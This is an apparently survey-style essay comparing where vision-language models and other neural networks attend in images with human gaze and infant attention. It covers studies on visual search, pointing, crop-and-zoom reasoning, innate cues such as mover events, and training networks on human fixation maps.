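*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 1,250 participants. People and three small Google models from 2025 had to say whether a display of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square, or a solid yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates correlated at 0.82 with people's. The correlation might reflect the displays more than any shared form of attention, because a target that resembles its surroundings is harder for any system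 to find.

People did better when the target was near the centre of the screen, but its position made little difference to the models. The models have no fovea, so the difficulty of finding a combination of features can arise without one, although Rosenholtz may still be right about its cause in people. Replacing some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles made the search easier for people but harder for the models. People probably found it easier because they could ignore everything blue and check the shapes of the few yellow items left.

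When the target was absent, people generally searched for longer and made fewer mistakes. The models had to answer immediately with a single digit. With the hardest displays, they tended to give the same answer whether or not the target was there, and in one type of three-dimensional display they missed it in up to 79% of trials. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can spend longer on a hard display. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) uses the length of that reasoning in place of reaction time. According to Zhang and colleagues, these models also show a reversal between trials with and without a target.

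*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports that vision-language models do worse on visual tasks that take people longer. It attributes this to the models' difficulty in inspecting items one after another.

### Asking models to point

Researchers can also find out what a model prioritises by asking it for coordinates. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Han Zhang (2026) gave two models 4,887 photographs that people had already viewed while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The models listed where they would look to find a particular object in one task and to remember the scene in the other.

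The most useful test is a search for something that isn't in the picture, because the model can't succeed by locating the object. On these pictures, maps of Qwen3-VL's points for the search task correlated at 0.45 with the gaze of people searching for the same object and 0.19 with the gaze of people memorising the scene. Its points for the memory task correlated at 0.48 with the memorisers' gaze and 0.35 with the searchers'. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern. Neither model was trained specifically on gaze, but in search both matched people better than DeepGaze II, which was trained on fixations and scored 0.30.

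In search, however, the models matched the order of human fixations only about as well as a random ordering of the same points did. Qwen3-VL often answered that the object was absent before listing the places where it might have been. The models' attention weights changed with the task in the same direction as their answers but matched human gaze less closely than the answers did.

A model's answer may also reflect what it has learned about people. The memory prompt asked where the model would naturally look, and the model's training text presumably included many descriptions of what catches the eye. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked models to predict visual attention and found that the predictions broadly matched human gaze. Predicting gaze well requires knowledge of human attention, but a model could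 have this knowledge without using it to direct its own processing.

### Cropping and zooming

Some models can now look again at part of a picture. In a method that OpenAI's o3 popularised, the model gives the coordinates of a box, a program returns that part of the picture at higher resolution, and the model continues reasoning with the new image. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes this crop-and-zoom tool as one of the most widely used in recent research. The method resembles hard attention, except that the model has already seen the whole picture.

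Models such as DeepEyes learn where to zoom by reinforcement learning. Designers can also reward the choice of region more directly. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), CodeVision's training includes a reward for crops that overlap more with a target region, so the training signal partly specifies where the model should look.

A crop does not always reliably show what the model used. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites evidence that most of the improvement from this training comes from the model's own ability rather than from the enlarged images.

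Nobody appears to have compared these crops with human gaze directly. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, where they studied models that give the coordinates of what they are discussing as they reason. They include DeepEyes in their accuracy comparison but give no gaze score for it.

Their participants answered questions that involved reading charts, counting things or finding something in a picture. The researchers turned each model's points into a smooth map and measured how much more probable it made the human fixations than a uniform map would. Each extra bit in the score doubles the typical probability. Maps from one half of the participants scored 1.97 bits on the other half's fixations, so the typical probability was nearly four times that under a uniform map. The original model, a version of Qwen3-VL, scored 0.46 bits.

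Sarch and colleagues then trained this model on examples of reasoning that included coordinates, which another model had written without access to gaze data. Its score rose to 0.71. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model almost entirely for correct answers raised the score to 0.99. Learning to solve the task therefore brought the model's points closer to human gaze, although the match remained far below the agreement between people. Much of the gain came from pointing to more places. The share of human fixations near one of the model's points rose from 38% to 52%, while the share of its points near a human fixation hardly changed.

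The examples mattered too, because reinforcement learning without them gave a score of only 0.60. Rewarding correct answers can make a model's visual attention more human-like, but how much depends on the attention patterns the model has when that training begins.

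## Networks given a built-in cue or trained on human gaze

Training on a task doesn't always lead a network to attend to what people attend to. Some researchers have tried to supply the missing bias by building in a simple cue and letting the network learn from whatever the cue picks out, much as Conspec is supposed to start a baby's learning about faces. Others have recorded where people look and trained the network to match.

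### Learning about hands from the objects they move

Hands are hard to learn about from images alone because they are small, constantly change shape, and are rarely the most conspicuous thing in view. But babies take an early interest in them, especially in hands that are handling something. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, found that the general-purpose methods of the time did not learn about hands from video. They therefore gave their model a built-in detector for "mover events", in which a moving region of the image touches a stationary region and makes it move or change.

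The detector doesn't have to recognise any object. It divides each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and registers a mover event when the following happens in one cell:

1. The cell looks the same for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell, and motion leaves it again within a second.
3. The cell is stable for another two seconds.
4. Its appearance is different from what it was at the start.

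A hand picking up a cup meets all these conditions because the cup is gone afterwards, but a ball rolling past does not meet them all, since the cell looks the same once the ball has left.

The model learned from about 65 minutes of black-and-white video of people walking, gesturing and moving things on tables. At each mover event, it cut out a patch of the image around the cell and followed the moving region for two seconds to collect more views. It then trained an ordinary classifier to separate 2,500 of these patches from 2,500 patches of the surroundings. Nobody labelled the data, and only about 65% of the mover patches contained a hand. The classifier still learned to recognize hands, probably because they looked more alike than the contents of the other mover patches did. It was right 97% of the time when it identified a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands in the video, mostly those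 grasping something.

The model found the rest using two methods that trained each other. One recognised hands by their appearance, and the other by their position relative to the face and other body parts. If a hand had an unfamiliar shape but was in a familiar position, the position method found it and the appearance method learned the new shape. If a familiar shape turned up in a new position, the position method learned from the appearance method. After three passes through the video, the model performed almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

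Ullman and colleagues also tried other cues in place of mover events. For each one, they took the 2,500 image patches that the cue favoured most, or a random 2,500 in the case of mover events, and counted the hands:

| Cue | Patches that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Visual salience | 0.5% |
| Likelihood of containing some object | 0.2% |
| Features typical of pictures with people in them | 1.8% |
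| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

The first two cues gave too few hands to train a detector. Training on motion in general produced a usable but much worse detector. A detector trained on views of one's own hands, another possible source of examples for a baby, did badly on other people's hands. Its training video came from a camera near an adult's head. For freely moving hands, it was right about 15% of the time at the setting where the mover-trained detector was right 97% of the time.

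*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* generalizes from this work, arguing that a method which only models the statistics of its input will miss things that are statistically weak but matter to the animal, so the brain needs special internal signals to learn about them. Its example is the indigo bunting, which learns the pattern of the constellations before it leaves the nest and later navigates by them when it migrates.

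The claim that hands can't be learned without such a cue now looks weaker than the demonstration that the cue works. The methods that failed in 2012 were much weaker than current ones, and the DINO networks that Yamamoto's team tested came to favour faces and eyes without a built-in cue. But those networks learned from a huge collection of photographs composed by people, while the mover model learned from about an hour of video. Training a current self-supervised network on the same video would show whether the cue is still necessary or only reduces the amount of data needed.

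Besides its one cue, the model had a built-in ability to track a moving region, an association between hands and faces, and a ready-made face detector. Ullman and colleagues justify the face detector by citing the evidence for an early face bias, including Sugita's monkeys, so they assume the bias that is most in dispute. They leave open whether babies are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them from something simpler. They also filmed with a fixed camera, whereas a baby's eye and head movements would shift the whole image and make it harder to tell when a cell is stable.

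The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised with masked carers could have become interested in hands because of a mover cue as well as because hands brought rewards. The gloved hands that fed them and played with them would have set off a mover detector constantly. Ullman and colleagues propose a relevant experiment in which young monkeys regularly see an artificial device move objects. The brain regions that normally respond to hands might then come to respond to the device. If the device never delivered food or play, reward could not explain this response.

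### From hands to the direction of gaze

The model then used the same cue to learn to tell where a person is looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the model found the face in the picture and stored it with the direction from the face to the event, as the probable gaze direction. To estimate where a new face was looking, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to the closest matches.

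Ullman and colleagues used videos of eight people moving objects around a table, training the model on seven of them and testing it on the eighth. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers who saw the same cut-out faces. A detector for a simple physical event had thus led to a skill with no obvious connection to it. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) extends the idea to a model that uses early concepts of animacy and goals to learn to predict what will happen next in a scene, and reports that having these concepts first is an advantage.

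Children who grew up with very blurred vision provide a partial test of the account. Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, studied 19 Ethiopian children who had had dense cataracts in both eyes since early infancy and did not have surgery until they were about 11 on average. They compared them with 11 children who had had surgery within months of birth and with 88 children with normal vision. In the main experiment, a child touched the nose of a face on a screen, and then either the head or just the eyes turned to one side. A balloon appeared 300 milliseconds later, and the child had to touch it as quickly as possible. The table gives the average time saved when the balloon was on the side the face had turned to:

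| Group | Head turned | Only the eyes turned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vision | 42 ms | 52 ms |
| Early surgery | 30 ms | 40 ms |
| Late surgery | 60 ms | 1.5 ms |

The children with late surgery followed heads at least as well as the others, but not eyes. Poor eyesight after the operation doesn't explain this, because only children who could see the difference between moving and still eyes took part, and children with normal vision followed the eyes even in pictures blurrier than the patients' vision after surgery.

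The researchers then ran the mover model on blurred video. Even with the strongest blur, more than 60% of the mover events it detected were real contacts between a hand and an object. A network trained on these events could judge gaze direction from blurred faces about as well as people do. Blur that strong hides the position of the eyes but not the direction of the head, so a child with cataracts could have learned to follow heads before surgery. Three children tested before their operations did follow heads and not eyes, though the sample is too small to prove much.

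It is harder to explain why the children didn't learn to follow eyes once they could see them. To check that the information was available, Zohary and colleagues trained a network to identify people from heavily blurred faces and then from less blurred ones. After the second stage, its internal features distinguished eyes turned left from eyes turned right 72% of the time, up from 51%, about chance. The researchers think the late-treated children had got used to ignoring eyes. Unlike the other children, they did not look longer at the eyes than at the nose and mouth, so they would seldom have noticed where someone's eyes were pointing when that person reached for an object. The babies of blind parents also look less at eyes, and a blind parent's eyes don't indicate what the parent is about to pick up.

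The mover model doesn't predict this failure by itself. With sharper video, it would start to use the eyes, because it processes the whole face at every mover event. The account must therefore also assume that a habit of attention formed early can persist and keep out the data needed to change it. The monkeys reared without faces provide some support for this, since their early interest in hands was slow to fade. But these children had missed years of all detailed vision, so some other lasting deficit could be responsible.

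### Crude detectors as teachers in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has a broader theory of how inborn detectors could guide learning. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex and the amygdala, and a part whose circuits the genes specify, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. The second part contains crude detectors for things like a skittering spider or another person's face. They respond to simple patterns of shape and motion, so they make many mistakes, and they can't draw on anything the cortex has learned.

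According to Byrnes, these detectors provide the training signal for learning elsewhere. When the spider detector fires, it sets off a reaction such as a racing heart. A learning circuit predicts that reaction from what the cortex is representing at the time, and adjusts when its prediction differs from the actual reaction. Eventually the circuit can trigger the reaction without the detector, which would explain why people become nervous when someone merely mentions a spider behind them.

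This requires a shift of attention. If a person is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, the circuit would otherwise learn to associate the reaction with the singer. Byrnes proposes that the detector also turns the eyes to the spider and forces the cortex to process what they see, and that the circuit learns only while this is happening. In the simplest version of the two-process theory, Conspec affects learning only by changing what the baby looks at. Under Byrnes's proposal, an innate bias would also label what the baby sees and determine when learning takes place. The mover detector provides labels in a similar way.

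The main evidence against this concerns the detectors' location. Byrnes suggests that the visual ones are in the superior colliculus, but allows that they may be in a neighbouring structure. But when Yu and colleagues silenced the relay from the retina to the visual cortex in adult monkeys, neurons in the colliculus stopped responding to faces. If the colliculus gets its information about faces from the cortex, and the cortex has to learn everything from scratch, then the detector can't be an independent source of correct answers. Two possible replies are that early visual cortex has more innate structure than Byrnes allows, and that a newborn's colliculus works differently from an adult's. The neuroscientist Vlad Ayzenberg, who was not involved in the work, says in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that the same experiment in newborn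 monkeys would settle the developmental debate.

The objection affects the anatomy more than the principle, because Ullman's model shows that a crude detector can train a much better one, wherever in the brain the crude one might be. The model doesn't show that the brain learns about faces, spiders or hands this way, and Byrnes calls much of the detail guesswork, including how the brainstem would control attention and learning rates.

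### Training a transformer on human fixations

A researcher can also train a network directly on human attention data, without modeling how attention develops. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, did this with ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer already trained to name objects in photographs. The data came from SALICON, a collection of 15,000 photographs with maps of where people attended. SALICON's contributors used a mouse rather than an eye tracker, so its "fixations" are approximate.

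Knights changed only the self-attention weights, about a third of the network's parameters, and froze everything else. The training loss had two parts:

L = L_distill + λ L_KL

L_KL measures how far the network's attention map is from the human map for the same picture. L_distill measures how far the final class token has moved from its value in the original network. With λ set to 1, both parts had the same weight. Attention rollout produced the network's attention map. It averages the heads in each layer, then combines the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token.

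As a control, Knights trained a second copy of the network in the same way but shuffled the human maps, so that each photograph was paired with another photograph's map. This copy could learn what human maps have in common, such as a bright centre, but not where people look in a particular photograph.

On 5,000 new photographs, the tuned network matched the human maps better than the original and the control did on all five of Knights's measures. Knights then tested for three human tendencies: a preference for animate things (people and animals) over inanimate ones, a preference for small objects over large ones, and how concentrated attention is. Knights measured each preference as a difference in attention per pixel, on a scale where perfectly even attention would give every region about 0.20. Concentration was measured by entropy in bits, with lower values for more concentrated attention.

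The share of the gap between the original network and people that tuning closed is easy to calculate. For animate things it is:

(0.029 − 0.021) / (0.077 − 0.021) = 0.14

The same calculation for the other measures and for the control gives:

| | Preference for animate things | Preference for small objects | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.077 | 0.030 | 14.99 |
| Original network | 0.021 | −0.007 | 15.42 |
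| Shuffled control | 0.025 | −0.0004 | 15.41 |
| Tuned network | 0.029 | 0.009 | 15.38 |
| Gap closed by the control | 7% | 18% | 3% |
| Gap closed by tuning | 14% | 43% | 10% |

Tuning brought the network closer to humans on every measure, but the gap shrank by close to half only for the preference for small objects. The network's attention also remained very diffuse. Before tuning, its entropy was 15.42 bits, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 87% of the picture. Tuning reduced this to 85%, compared with 65% for the human maps.

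About half of the gain for animate things also appeared in the control, which was never trained on a correct map. Photographers tend to put people and animals near the middle, so a network that learned to attend to the middle would favour them more, even without any information about what is there. Knights emphasises that the tuned network gave animate regions much more attention than the original did (d = 0.78, a large effect), but its attention to inanimate objects rose by almost the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.33, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for animate ones. Most of the change was therefore a shift from the background to objects of any kind.

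Some preference for animate things was present before tuning, so training on object names had already produced part of it. Knights treats the human preference as an evolved priority, citing the experiments behind the animate-monitoring hypothesis. But the maps would affect a network the same way if people had learned the preference.

### Mimicry or a change in what the network uses

The tuned network named objects as accurately as before. Knights tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the results favoured equal accuracy over a difference by 222 to 1. The ratio was similar for distorted photographs, and 89 to 1 for a set with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

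This result is less surprising than the title *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* suggests. One part of the loss kept the class token close to its original value, and the frozen classifier uses only that token, so accuracy had to stay nearly the same if training succeeded. It is more interesting that the attention map could shift toward the places where people look while the token barely changed. One would expect this if attention maps are only weakly related to the information a network uses. In earlier experiments, researchers moved or removed attention sinks with little effect on the answers, which also suggests a weak relationship.

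Knights gives two arguments against the possibility that the network merely imitates the human maps. One is that the loss had no term for animals or object size. But the human maps already contain preferences for animals and small objects, so a network that copied them closely would acquire both by imitation alone.

The other argument is that tuning reversed the original network's preference for large objects, and Knights thinks that simple absorption of the human pattern could hardly do this. A short calculation suggests that it could. Suppose that the tuned map were just a blend of the original map and the human one, with a share w of the human map. The preference for small objects would then be:

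−0.007 + 0.037w

This becomes positive when w is above 0.19. The original preference was so close to zero that a blend with a human share of less than a fifth could reverse it. The three measures moved by different proportions, so the real change was not a uniform blend. Even so, a change of sign doesn't show that the network began to process objects differently.

Another network acquired a human-like bias towards animals from its training labels. People tend to group objects that look like animals with real animals, and their brain responses show the same grouping. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested several networks for this bias and found it only in one explicitly trained to put such objects in the same class as animals. The bias extended to objects the network had not seen in training. But the researchers had chosen the classes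 to produce the bias, so the result doesn't explain why people have it.

### Convolutional networks and blurred pictures

Knights also tried to tune a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a similar procedure, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7% and its correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights concludes that a transformer's attention can be adjusted separately from its knowledge of objects because attention has its own weights, whereas in a convolutional network the two are mixed.

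That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because ResNet-50 was trained differently from the transformer. ResNet-50 has no attention weights, so Knights used a map of which regions influenced the answer. Knights also trained only the last block of layers, halved the learning rate, and gave the human maps a hundredth of the weight they had for the transformer. The training was supposed to improve the match with people but made it worse, which looks more like a problem with the settings than a limit of convolutional networks.

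A 2022 experiment changed the training pictures instead of the loss. The researchers recorded the gaze of 48 people who were sorting photographs into 12 categories, such as dog, fish and house. They then blurred the least-viewed parts of each picture, about three quarters of the image, and continued training the convolutional network AlexNet on the results. A second version of AlexNet learned from pictures with only the most-viewed quarter blurred, and a third from normal ones.

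| Training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Median match with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Sharp where people looked | 82.2% | 0.23 |
| Blurred where people looked | 81.1% | 0.10 |

Training the network on pictures in which only the most-viewed parts were sharp did not make it significantly more human-like than ordinary training did. Blurring those parts instead made it clearly less human-like and reduced its attention to faces. It also made the network slightly worse at naming objects than blurring everything else did, even though only a third as much of each picture was blurred, so the places people look at are unusually informative. But a network that has already learned to recognise objects may already use most of that information, in which case blurring the rest of the picture gives it nothing new. The researchers also retrained only the end of the network,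 which may have kept its attention from changing much.

### Accuracy and human likeness

Drew Linsley, Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre and their colleagues have used a different kind of human map, collected through their online game ClickMe. Players marked the parts of a photograph most useful for recognising the object in it, and produced nearly half a million maps. Unlike fixations, these maps exclude places people look at out of curiosity or habit, or because something moved or stood out there, so they come closer to recording why a region matters for the task.

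The team later used these maps in a training method it calls harmonization. The network learns to name objects in the usual way, but its loss also increases when the pixels that influence its answer differ from the ones people marked. This requirement is stricter than Knights's, because a network can change its attention weights and still base its answer on the same information. To change which pixels influence its answer, it has to change how it uses the picture. Harmonized networks, including convolutional ones, became more human-like and more accurate, which is further evidence that the failure with ResNet-50 was not inevitable.

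Fel and colleagues developed the method because, among the 84 ImageNet-trained networks they compared, the most accurate were becoming less like people in which parts of a picture they relied on. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues found that the resemblance between networks and primate vision, which had once grown with accuracy, had levelled off or begun to decline. Knights cites their paper to support the point that better benchmark scores don't guarantee more biologically plausible strategies.

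One likely reason is that a photograph contains many clues to its label that people don't use, such as the texture of the background. A loss that counts only errors rewards a network for using any of them, and a more powerful network can find more. People have to recognise things in a few glances with a small fovea, and they have learned to see in a world where backgrounds change. Beyond a certain accuracy, improvement may come mostly from clues that people ignore or can't see.

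Despite this trend, accuracy and human likeness can be compatible. Harmonization and EVA's added controls improved both, and Knights improved one without reducing the other. The trade-off seems to occur when engineers optimise for accuracy alone. It also concerns which parts of a picture determine its label, a narrower question than where people look when they view a scene freely.

### Where people look and why

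A fixation map can have several causes. Someone may look at a dog because it is alive, because it might move, because it explains what the child next to it is doing, or because the photographer put it in the middle. The map is the same in each case, so a network trained to reproduce it gets no information about the cause. Murlidaran and colleagues instead rewarded an agent for understanding scenes, which gave it a reason to look at what helped it do so.

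Changing the task should reveal the difference, since people look at different parts of a picture when their task changes. A network with a copied free-viewing map would have no basis for doing this, while a system that looks for information could learn to look elsewhere if the reward changed. Another test would be to stop training Knights's network on human maps and continue training it on object names alone. Its new preferences should persist if they help with the task, but they might gradually revert if they were only an imitation, because nothing would maintain them.

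By this standard, the mover cue comes closer to providing a reason to attend to hands. It selects them because they make things happen, which is also why they are worth watching, and the model's learning about gaze relied on this. The cue also doesn't specify what hands look like, so the network learns that itself. But the designers already knew that mover events were worth detecting, and in an animal that knowledge would have to come from evolution or earlier learning.

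Human gaze can also help a network that isn't trained to copy it. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* describes networks trained on video from head-mounted eye trackers, cropped around the point where the wearer was looking. Without labels, the networks learned to give similar outputs for views close together in time. Toddlers' gaze from a single 12-minute play session was enough for the networks to learn to recognise objects from different angles. Networks trained on adults' gaze did significantly worse.

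The network seems to benefit from the toddlers' gaze because toddlers look longer at objects they are holding and often turn them while looking. This gives the network a series of different views of one object, which its learning rule needs. The network did not learn where to look and was not scored on how closely it resembled a toddler. The toddlers' way of looking produces good data for learning about objects, whether they were born with that habit or picked it up through play.
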